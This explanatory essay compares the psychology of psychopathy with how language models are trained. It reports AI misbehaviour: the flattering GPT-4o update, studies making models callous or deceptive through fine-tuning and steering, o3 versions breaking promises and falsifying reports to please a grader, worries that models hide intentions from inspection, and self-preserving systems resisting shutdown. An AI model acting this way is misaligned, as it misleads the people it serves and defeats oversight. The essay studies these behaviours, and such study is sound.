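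Rewarding kindness could in principle lead to concern for others. A child who shares for praise may keep sharing after the praise stops, but only if he has come to enjoy his friend's delight. Foulkes, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Social Reward Questionnaire—Adolescent Version and its association with callous–unemotional traits*, surveyed 568 pupils aged 11 to 16. Those with high callous-unemotional traits tended to report more enjoyment of cruelty and less of kindness. If a child gets no pleasure from kindness itself, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that its value will fade once the rewards end, halving after about two unrewarded acts at a learning rate of 0.3. The survey did not follow pupils over time, though, and teenagers may overstate how tough they are. Younger children may be better able to learn to enjoy being kind.

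The existing trials give good reason to use rewards and affection with callous children, because their conduct improves and fewer people get hurt, but little reason to think the children come to share other people's feelings. A better test would put treated children in the situation in the third column some months after the tokens had stopped, with observers who did not know which treatment each child had received. It would also record skin conductance or heart rate while another child was upset. If a treated boy left the toy alone but his body still did not react to crying, he would have learned to spare the girl in some way other than the one Blair describes.

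## Which of these signals AI training supplies

Ordinary life exposes a child to pain, other people's distress, approval and affection, so a child who learns little from one of these signals may still learn from another. An AI system gets only the signals that its developers put into its training. Some resemble those a child gets, but the differences affect what the system is likely to learn about harming people.

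### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in three ways.

Language model training starts with imitation. The model predicts each token in an enormous amount of human writing from the tokens before it. If it gave the token the writer chose a probability of p, its error is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make that token more probable. As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, bigger surprises cause bigger changes, but here the surprise concerns only what somebody wrote. For example, from a story about a boy who grabs a toy, the model learns that crying is likely to follow.

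Preference training usually comes next. Raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The raters may be people, or another AI model working from written principles. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

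A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that the rater chooses A. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly.

In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model tries to solve a maths problem, fix a program or complete a longer job, and an automatic check usually gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its successful attempts.

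| Signal for a child | Imitative training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | Descriptions of pain | A low score | A low reward |
| Others' distress | Descriptions of distress and of how people respond | Only if raters mark down hurtful replies | Only if the check counts harm |
| Approval | Descriptions of praise and blame | The main signal | Usually only for getting the task right |
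| Warmth | Descriptions of affection | No lasting relationship with the rater | None |

A low score is a weak counterpart to pain because it is only a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the model, while a shock is unpleasant even to a child who has learned nothing yet. Warmth has no real counterpart. Kochanska's fearless toddlers seemed to adopt their mothers' rules because they enjoyed their mothers' company, but a model normally remembers nothing of one training conversation when the next begins.

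Imitative training supplies descriptions of every kind of signal, but not the signals themselves. A model trained this way may seem like Cleckley's patients, who spoke fluently of remorse without feeling it, but it differs from them because its predictions become its actions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A person who predicts the sound of a kind friend's reply must still decide to speak, whereas a language model outputs the reply it predicts. Imitation can therefore produce considerate conduct without any of the signals from which the imitated people learned it.

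### One number for reward and punishment

In Blair's 2004 experiment, people with psychopathy responded normally to rewards but learned poorly from punishments. Standard reinforcement learning has no separate punishment system that could fail in this way. It uses a single number, the reward, and many algorithms subtract the average reward from it before updating the model. The difference, called the advantage, makes an answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

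Suppose a model writes two answers to the same question, one good and one bad. A developer could reward the good answer or punish the bad one:

| Scoring | Good answer | Bad answer | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the good answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Punish the bad answer | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

The advantages are identical, so the model changes in exactly the same way.

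Some algorithms also divide the advantages by the spread of the rewards, so with two answers, a penalty of 2,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The people with psychopathy in Blair's game also reacted about equally to penalties of those sizes, but the resemblance is superficial because the algorithm only rescales the numbers. If a group of answers has several different scores, the worst still gets the most negative advantage.

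The sign of the reward can matter when a system chooses how long to continue. A reward of −1 per step teaches it to finish quickly, while +1 per step teaches it to keep going. Developers can also give negative advantages extra weight, much as Oba's model of human learning had separate rates for results that were better and worse than expected. Neither adjustment makes a system care about anyone, which would first require that harming someone lowers the reward.

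### When approval rewards harm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had looked good because users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

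Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a hopeless business. If the chatbot calls the plan brilliant, he gives it a thumbs-up. He loses the money a year later, but nothing about the loss reaches the training algorithm. If the chatbot warns him, he may well give it a thumbs-down. Training on his ratings would teach the chatbot to encourage him.

The crying girl in Blair's account gives a very different signal from a thumbs-down, because her distress immediately follows the harm. Disagreement with the user may be the best predictor of a thumbs-down, so a chatbot may learn to avoid disagreeing, much as a smacked child learns to fear the parent.

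Approval is still useful if the people giving it look for harm. A trained rater can mark down the flattering reply after thinking about what will happen to the man's savings. This resembles the teaching that Blair and Morton considered most effective, in which an adult directs a child's attention to the victim. But the rater has to foresee the harm, and the model learns from the rater's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

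### Does AI need to learn from punishment?

In 2022 the AI researcher Cameron Berg drew two lessons for AI from the psychology of psychopathy. He concluded from Drayton's perspective-taking experiment that people with psychopathy take other people's points of view only when they choose to. He therefore argued that an AI system should predict how each possible action would affect others and use the prediction in its decision, with no way of skipping this step. He also concluded from Blair's 2004 experiment that AI systems must learn robustly from punishment as well as reward.

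Berg suspected that this second ability might not arise by default. Developers may find it easier to specify what they want than what they don't want, and if AI systems turn out to be sentient, punishing them may seem cruel. He also thought that brains handle approach and avoidance with largely separate systems, and that AI systems with many goals might develop a similar division.

Byrnes replied that words such as "deficit" assume something is broken, when people with psychopathy may simply find different things unpleasant. They may have learned not to think about other people's feelings because doing so never felt rewarding. He also suggested that the participants in Blair's game might have been pressing the key partly for fun. The data fit this last suggestion poorly, since people pressing for fun should also have missed fewer of the winning numbers than the comparison group, and these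 participants did not.

Byrnes's broader point is harder to dismiss, because Atanassova's experiments give some support to both weak feeling and faulty learning. He also predicted that a child with a psychopathic disposition would become a psychopath even if raised entirely with rewards. He based this on twin and adoption studies, in which the family a child grows up in has little effect on adult behaviour. The trials in which parent training reduced children's callous traits are some evidence against his prediction, but they did not follow the children into adulthood.

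For AI, the dispute is about whether to change the learning algorithm or the reward. Standard algorithms already learn readily from low rewards, so Byrnes's explanation is more relevant. An agent can also learn well from punishment while being completely indifferent to other people. Suppose the boy in the toy case does not mind the girl's crying at all, but a teacher who catches him imposes a penalty worth 4. The toy is worth 1, so he takes it only if he thinks the chance of being caught is below a quarter. Learning better from punishment helps him judge more accurately when stealing is safe.

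### Noticing distress and being affected by it

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation relevant to Berg's other proposal, automatic modelling of others. One simulated agent had food and its partner had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and at every step high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low. The agent with food could eat it to make its own energy high, or pass it to its partner to make the partner's energy high.

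The researchers gave the agent a measure of need, called drive, and rewarded the agent for reducing it. Drive was −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when the agent's energy was high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3, when its energy was low. In some versions, the agent could observe its partner's energy. In others, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so the agent's drive was higher when its partner's energy was low.

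These settings show what the agent should do when its own energy is high and its partner's is low:

| What counts towards the agent's drive | Expected drive after eating | Expected drive after passing the food |
|---|---|---|
| Its own energy | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own energy and half its partner's drive | 1.55 | 0.37 |

An agent that considers only its own energy does better by eating than by sharing, even when it can clearly see that its partner is starving. In the simulation, agents did not learn to share unless their partner's need counted towards their own. Of those that did, agents that could observe their partner passed food mainly when it was needed, while the rest passed it constantly.

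Prediction alone is therefore not enough. Berg also wanted the system to treat making someone sad as a bad outcome, which is close to what the researchers programmed. They put concern for the partner into the reward by hand, so the simulation shows that such concern works but doesn't explain where it might come from.

Yoshida and Man also had agents work out their partner's state from its outward expression. An agent first learned to read its own expressions, whose causes it knew, and then applied this to its partner. This worked because every agent expressed its state in the same way. People and AI systems don't share a way of expressing their states, so an AI system would have to learn to read human distress from another source, such as human writing.

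### Artificial vulnerability

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that AI with only the intellectual side of empathy would tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and that it would need to be vulnerable itself to have full empathy. Kingson Man and the neurologist Antonio Damasio had already outlined a way to make AI vulnerable in 2019. A system would monitor internal variables representing its health and try to keep them in balance. Crable writes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article, that harmful actions would upset this balance and good ones would restore it.

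The article describes AI as worse in one respect than a human sociopath, who at least fears for himself. But fear for oneself does not seem to be what people with psychopathy lack most. They can be hurt and will die like everyone else, and the prisoners in the Wisconsin experiment learned to fear a shock. S.M. fears almost no external danger, yet is not callous. Vulnerability is therefore not enough to produce concern for others, and fear of external danger is not necessary for it. The best evidence for the proposal is probably Atanassova's finding that people who felt electric shocks less also showed less empathy for pain, though this did not hold for every kind of pain.

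Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to explain how vulnerability could lead to concern for others. An agent that can be permanently damaged has reason to preserve its future options. Other agents can increase those options by cooperating or reduce them by competing, so over a long enough period the agent benefits from keeping others in good condition. It may also come to treat reliable partners as an extension of itself.

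The first part of this is enlightened self-interest, which lasts only while the other party is useful. A powerful AI system might not need people for long. Yoshida and Man's results also count against the idea that concern arises from shared danger. Each run of their simulation ended if either agent went hungry for ten steps in a row, yet the agents that considered only their own energy still did not share. The test is not entirely fair, because the agents were rewarded for restoring energy, not for surviving. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the same work as support for extending the self to include others, but in that work the programmers built the extension in.

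They acknowledge that a system motivated to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected, but they answer that a powerful system with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. That is possible, but developers can choose not to build either kind of system.

A different objection is that a system able to suffer could be wronged. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial conscious experience, because it might create suffering. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument rests on a category error. The dispute is unresolved, but it creates a dilemma for artificial vulnerability. If "health" is only a variable in a program, nobody suffers, but it is unclear what the variable adds that an ordinary reward could not. If the method works only when the system feels the damage,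 developers would have to create a system that can suffer in order to protect people from that system.

### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Byrnes thinks that human kindness depends on specific rewards built into the brain. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he defines reward as a signal inside the brain. Cheese is not itself a reward, but eating it produces reward signals in a hungry mouse. He proposes that evolution gave people two such signals that matter especially for AI:

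- **Sympathy reward** is positive when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and negative when they seem to suffer.
- **Approval reward** is positive when such a person seems to think well of us, and negative when they seem to think badly of us.

Sympathy reward plays nearly the same role as s, the boy's sensitivity to distress in the toy case. But in Blair's account the unpleasantness becomes attached to the act of grabbing, while in Byrnes's it depends on what the boy currently believes about the girl, and just imagining her unhappiness can trigger it.

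If someone's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people can feel better by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is really doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. He explains this attention partly by approval reward, since it feels good to imagine that others see us as compassionate. Attention matters in his account much as it does in Newman's, because a person who is not thinking about the victim gets no sympathy reward.

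He suspects that people with psychopathy get weak signals of both kinds because arousal multiplies the signals and their bodies are less easily aroused. This fits the weak sweating in some experiments, but the evidence on arousal in psychopathy is mixed. The brain circuit he proposes is also hypothetical, and nobody has yet identified the groups of cells it would need.

Giving an AI system these rewards would create new problems. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes warns that a powerful system with sympathy reward alone might strap everyone down and keep them blissful on heroin. He hopes approval reward would prevent this, because it leads people to take pride in being honest and to respect what others want. A system could also extend sympathy to the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to extend it to humans.

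Byrnes's greatest doubt about approval reward is whether it would keep a very powerful system behaving well. People may behave well partly because there is always some chance of getting caught. A system far more capable than its overseers could become certain that they would never catch it, or could manipulate them into admiring it. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild case of earning approval without deserving it. Byrnes counters that people also care how they would look to someone who cannot be manipulated, such as Jesus or a fictional hero, but he is unsure whether such pride could last without occasional real disapproval.

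### Could empathy arise without a special drive?

If empathy came automatically with intelligence, developers would not need to design any of this. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argued that it largely does, at least in minds built like those of mammals:

1. The brain builds a model of the world that represents similar things in similar ways. Storing "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" as entirely unrelated ideas would waste space and slow down learning.
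2. The brain also learns to predict how good or bad any situation will be, including situations it has never been in.
3. Since "she is in pain" resembles "I am in pain", the brain predicts that it will be bad too. Her pain then feels unpleasant, even to someone whose built-in rewards are entirely selfish.

This would explain why people usually empathise more with those who resemble them. Millidge attributes psychopathy to a general fault in learning what is good or bad, with weak empathy as one result. This is close to Blair's view, and both are hard to reconcile with findings of normal reward learning.

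Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with the example of tofu and feta. They look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, until the first bite corrects the mistake. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the baby gets no hug, so its brain learns the difference.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this could happen quickly. If watching another child get a hug starts with a borrowed value of 0.5, the real reward is zero and the learning rate is 0.3, the value falls to 0.08 after five hugs. Most adults still care about other people after seeing far more than five hugs, so something must stop the correction.

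In his exchange with Byrnes, Millidge agreed that people often lose empathy with repeated exposure. He suggested that when empathy lasts, the brain detects the feeling picked up from the other person and adds a real reward, positive or negative depending on whether that person is a friend. This concedes much of Byrnes's point, because such a mechanism is effectively a special drive. Millidge's claim that developers can build on the overlap between self and other still stands.

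The correction also needs continued learning, so if developers stop updating a model before the borrowed value has disappeared, some of it could remain in use. But a language model never had pains and hugs of its own to borrow from, so it is unclear what would spill over.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthless AI

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that superintelligent AI will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies. The argument runs as follows:

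1. An AI system that runs innovative companies for years, or invents new sciences, cannot be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the right ones.
2. In practice there are two explanations. It may copy skilled humans, or it may want certain outcomes and search for whatever actions bring them about. Byrnes calls the second consequentialism.
3. A powerful search uses any means available. Told that lying is bad, the system learns that getting caught lying is bad. Told to make someone happy, it may drug them.
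4. Humans also pursue outcomes, but evolution gave them social drives that make most of them something other than ruthless. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward that reliably does the same for AI.
5. Today's language models are milder because they got most of their abilities by copying people. Copying cannot take a system arbitrarily far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will require consequentialism.

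Calling the system Byrnes fears a "sociopath" is slightly misleading, because it would have no sympathy but would learn very well from losses. The people in Blair's and Newman's experiments often kept losing when they should have stopped, and Cleckley's patients repeatedly wrecked their own lives.

A reader of the essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so the models' abilities may no longer come mainly from imitation. Byrnes answered that developers can use more computing power for reinforcement learning without erasing the effects of imitation. He said that a model that was trained by reinforcement learning alone and wasn't ruthless would definitely confuse him and make him doubt his view. A kind model whose written reasoning was no longer recognisable as any language probably would too.

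The objection weakens his explanation of why current models are mild more than it weakens his warning. If reinforcement learning comes to matter more than imitation, his argument implies that models will become more ruthless. His claim that language models cannot make open-ended discoveries is less secure, because they have improved quickly. But his warning does not depend on that claim, since he expects the same result whether superintelligence comes from language models or something else.

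Other readers questioned whether pursuing outcomes has to be ruthless. They suggested that developers could train a model to have a good character and then let it become an excellent scientist or entrepreneur, as many decent people do. Byrnes doubts that the character would survive if the model went on learning for the equivalent of centuries. He argues that the model would need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that ideas that met it would gradually replace what the model had learned from people.

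One reader suggested continuing the character training throughout, which might help. Suppose each round of new learning replaces a tenth of what shapes the model's behaviour. After 50 rounds, only 0.5% of the original influence is left, but if a fifth of every round is character training, the influence of good character never falls below 20%. However, developers can't really divide up influence like this, and a model might learn to display good character during that fifth of its training and ignore it the rest of the time.

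Another reader argued that human evolution also selected people for seeming trustworthy, and mostly produced people who are. The reader added that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them is hard to keep up, and that developers can inspect an AI system far more closely than people can inspect one another. Byrnes replied that pretending is hard mainly for people who do care. He also rejects the comparison because evolution shaped people's rewards, while AI developers write the reward and training shapes only the behaviour. If developers used inspection to penalise bad intentions, they might teach the system to hide them.

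His reply about evolution is the stronger of the two, since training does not make a programmer's reward kinder. But developers can revise a reward after seeing what it produces, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The process as a whole therefore includes some selection of rewards, though only against faults that somebody notices in time.

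## Experiments on callous and caring behaviour in AI systems

Byrnes's warning is about superintelligent systems, which nobody can test yet. But researchers can make existing language models more callous or more considerate and see what else changes. They can also build simple simulated agents and set how much those agents care about each other.

### Training models to give callous answers

Psychologists use the term "Dark Triad" for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a little training on these traits would make language models callous more generally. They fine-tuned seven models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, by training the finished models further on a small set of examples.

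Each example paired a personality questionnaire item with whichever answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", gave the darkest score. The team balanced the two answers so that the models could not learn to agree with everything. The smallest set, for Machiavellianism, had 36 items. The psychopathy set had 64, though OpenAI's rules prohibited training its models on 20 of them.

The researchers then gave the models a different questionnaire, moral dilemmas and a game in which lying pays. The table gives averages across models:

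| Measure | Before | After psychopathy items | After Machiavellianism items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Accepts harm that brings too little benefit to justify it | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Accepts harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| Self-rated understanding of others' emotions (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 |

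The callousness clearly spread beyond the training examples, which included no dilemmas or games. But the models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher for psychopathy than those trained on psychopathy itself. The models seem to have learned to answer as a generally nasty character, which would be easy for a system trained on text about thousands of them. The training also made the models worse at following instructions.

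Lulla and colleagues had given 318 human volunteers the same tests, along with several games of risk and strategy. In one game, each pump of a balloon earned money until it burst. They did not give these games to the models because the games depend on feedback from one trial to the next. The balloon game is the closest of their tests to Newman's card game, so the study provides no evidence on whether the callous models also learned poorly from losses.

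### Turning up callousness inside a model

The March study did not examine what had changed inside the models. Two months later Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, looked inside one of the seven, Llama 3.3 70B. Cameron Berg is the researcher who had argued in 2022 that AI must learn robustly from punishment. The experiment did not fine-tune the model. It went as follows:

1. Llama responds to 140 questionnaire items, once as a ruthless manipulator and once as a kind person.
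2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits Llama's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a particular theme.
3. The researchers pick the three features that best distinguish the ruthless answers from the kind ones. Their labels are "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".
4. The researchers artificially strengthen these features while Llama takes new tests without playing a character. This is called steering.

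Steering raised Llama's callousness score from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, while its self-rated ability to read emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. In 12 short stories about situations such as a colleague's mistake, its choices became more ruthless, rising 0.77 points on a five-point scale, from 1.38 to 2.15. Berg and Lulla report this as a difference of 10.62 standard deviations. The figure is so large because their standard deviation measures variation between five runs of the same model, which gave nearly identical results, so it isn't comparable with the human differences of 0.2 to 0.4 described earlier.

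They also found no increase in deception, and suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes. In their lying game, Llama gave the same answers in every condition, even when they told it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game was probably too insensitive to reveal much. Two of the 12 stories are better evidence, because the Machiavellian instruction changed Llama's answers to them, while under steering the answers stayed at the most honest score. But two stories are weak evidence for separate processes, particularly since fine-tuning had increased lying in the earlier study.

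Berg and Lulla also steered Llama with three features whose labels matched words such as "narcissistic". This raised its Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not change its choices in the stories. They conclude that such features may change a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour.

This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires, but the two sets of features did not have cleanly separate effects. The same features raised Llama's acceptance of unjustified harm in the moral dilemmas from 20% to 46%, almost as much as the first set did (48%). Steering the first set in the opposite direction, which should have made Llama kinder, also raised acceptance, to 40%. Since steering in either direction made the model accept more harm, some of the effect may come from disrupting its judgment rather than from callousness.

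### Reading about well-behaved AI

The text used in language models' imitative training contains a great deal about AI, including stories about murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material affects how a model behaves. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

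One model read ordinary text, and another read text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI. Two more read ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which an AI system was tempted to do something like deceive its developers. In one set of documents it resisted, and in the other it gave in. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of similar situations. The table shows how often they chose the bad one:

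| What the model read | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit lasted through further training as a chat assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, assistants earlier trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for those trained on the documents about well-behaved AI.

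The team also gave the models a multiple-choice personality test. In one question, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as revenge, and two of the four replies are callous. According to the paper, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI scored lower on psychopathy than the models trained on ordinary text or text about badly behaved AI. However, one of the paper's figure captions lists the lowest scores for a model trained on filtered text plus documents about badly behaved AI. If the caption is correct, training on good examples is not the only way to lower the score.

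The model whose training text contained little about AI scored higher on the dark traits than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and that its answers were closer to guesses. Pure guessing would give callous answers half the time, so a model can get a high psychopathy score without having any disposition at all.

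General traits such as agreeableness barely changed, and the researchers think their documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. They also added kind AI companions to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but this worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation in the test.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a follow-up with a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on the same invented documents, then used reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other reasoning problems. The documents still had the expected effect on Tice's questions, but it was smaller. In a conversational test of sustained concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In longer tasks where the models could act,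 the documents made no overall difference.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making the model think more about good and bad behaviour. This is speculative, but given the follow-up, these documents alone are unlikely to give a model a general concern for people. The models seem instead to have learned the right answer to a certain kind of question.

### Making "you" resemble "Bob"

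Another approach is to build in the overlap between self and other that Millidge thinks empathy comes from. In brain scans, unusually altruistic people have shown more similar responses to their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits have shown less similar responses to their own pain and other people's. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to increase self-other overlap in three language models and tested whether this made the models more honest.

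In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model can point him to the right room or the wrong one. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "You intend to steal the lamp" and "Bob intends to steal the lamp", each followed by a request to recommend a room to that person. They then adjusted the model so that its internal activity was more similar for the two sentences in each pair.

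| Model | Lies to Bob, before | Lies to Bob, after | Lies in a new treasure-hunt story, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 3% | 0% |

Before the training, the models lied in almost every answer in the treasure-hunt story. After it, the larger models no longer lied, but the smallest did not improve at all. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The trained models could still work out what Bob believed when he had seen something different, so the training had not entirely merged the two characters.

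The result concerns honesty rather than kindness. A model asked to recommend a room to itself would choose the one with the valuable object. If the training makes it treat Bob's question like its own, it will name the same room, whether or not it cares what happens to Bob. Vaiana, one of the researchers, told a critic that the aim was only to test whether the method could remove deception under the paper's conditions. To test for concern, the researchers could use a story in which the truthful answer would get Bob hurt and see whether the model warned him.

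### Caring agents in toy worlds

Carauleanu's team also tried the method on two simulated agents on a simple map. A blue agent had information on which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent followed it. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, and it learned to do so. After overlap training, it mostly went straight to the goal, although the reward for deception remained.

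Here "self" meant that the red agent was out of sight and "other" meant that it was nearby. The training therefore taught the blue agent to respond the same way whether or not the red agent was following. This stops the blue agent from luring the red agent into a trap, but it is closer to ignoring the red agent than to caring about it.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built concern directly into agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, the players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

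Active inference is a theory in which agents act to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In these games, the part that represents the agent's goals is simply the expected payoff with its sign reversed. An agent values each outcome at

(1 − λ) × its own points + λ × its partner's points,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so in a single round it pays to cooperate once λ is above 0.4. The simulated agents also looked ahead and chose with some randomness, so their behaviour changed more gradually.

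Agents with λ at 0 did not start to cooperate when the researchers gave them a better way of predicting their partners. When both agents had a high λ, they cooperated steadily. The first result agrees with Yoshida and Man's simulation of food sharing, in which seeing a partner's need was not enough to make an agent share.

Concern also made agents easy to exploit. If λ is 0.5 and the partner always defects, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1, so the agent keeps cooperating and gets nothing for itself. A developer who wanted a caring system would therefore have to decide how it should treat someone who takes advantage of it.

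Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for concern for others inside very small neural networks. Biological mirror neurons are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Wyrick's networks learned to choose moves for Frog in a game with another player, Toad. Either player could run short of energy, and Frog could sacrifice one unit to give Toad two.

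In one network, four of the 17 units in the first layer were more active when either player was in distress. For example, one unit's average activity was 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was and 0.039 when Toad was. But the game represented distress in both players with the number 9, so a unit that only detected a 9 could produce this pattern. The networks also learned to help from Wyrick's training examples, which labelled helping as the correct move in some situations, so they did not discover independently that Toad's distress mattered.

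The shared responses were strongest early in training and weakened as a network improved. This fits Byrnes's tofu-and-feta argument that further learning separates things that at first seemed alike. However, a game this simple is weak evidence about empathy.

### Does siding with the grader resemble reward-dominant responding?

In reinforcement learning, a program or model called a grader scores a model's answers, and training rewards whatever answers the grader accepts. A model might therefore learn to produce those answers even when it has information that its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning. These versions had no safety training, so they were not the model OpenAI released.

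To give two copies of the model different beliefs, the team first trained one on invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. They trained the other on documents describing the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

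| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The team found a similar pattern when the models could falsify a report. It also ran 14 sets of coding tasks in which the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or leaders, but the outcomes of conflicts between users and leaders changed little across versions, so the late version was not just more suggestible. The evidence comes from only one training run and mostly short tasks, but a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader much more than the original did.

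Reward-dominant responding means carrying on despite losses, as prisoners with psychopathy did in Newman's card game. The late version of o3 gave up honesty for reward, but it almost stopped breaking its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It was therefore more sensitive to the likely result than the early version was, which does not fit reward-dominant responding.

A closer human comparison is a boy who leaves a girl's toy alone only while an adult is handing out tokens. He learns well from rewards, but his good behaviour depends on who is giving them. The result also fits Byrnes's expectation that models become more ruthless as reinforcement learning matters more, although pleasing a grader is not the same as being indifferent to people.

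To test for reward-dominant responding itself, researchers could give a model a new task in which one action earns points at first and then starts to lose them. They would need to check that the model had detected the change and was still trying to earn points. If it kept choosing the action anyway, the comparison with the card game would be much better.

### What would show a shared mechanism?

People with psychopathy can often identify emotions that affect them little, and Llama's answers under steering showed a similar pattern. But language models are trained on text about psychopathy. If a researcher asked a model to play a psychopathic prisoner in Blair's passive avoidance game, it might keep pressing for the losing numbers because it had learned from that text that such prisoners do, even if its own ability to learn from losses were normal.

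Questionnaires have the same problem. A person who reports feeling no guilt may be answering dishonestly, but has past experience to draw on. Lulla's models had learned which answers to give from a few dozen examples, and had no history of hurting people and feeling nothing.

Similar mistakes can also have different causes even when nobody is acting, as the human experiments on punishment showed. To find the cause in a model, researchers have to change one part of the process and see what happens, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader. For Blair's account, an experiment might go like this:

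1. Train an agent by trial and error in an invented world where some actions win points, some lose points and some upset another character. The rules should be new, so that the agent can't rely on anything it has read.
2. Find the internal signal that the agent uses to learn from the character's distress.
3. Train a second copy in the same way, but weaken that signal throughout its training.
4. Restore the signal in the second copy and see how both copies treat the character.

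If the fault works as Blair describes, the second copy should keep upsetting the character at first, because it never learned which actions to avoid. It should improve only after seeing the distress again with the signal working. If the fault is instead the kind Newman describes, the agent has learned which actions to avoid but overlooks the character while chasing points, so it should behave better as soon as something draws its attention to the character.

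Even a clear result would show only that a weak distress signal can make a machine callous. To argue that people with psychopathy have the same fault, researchers would also need to strengthen the signal in those people and check whether they later hurt others less.
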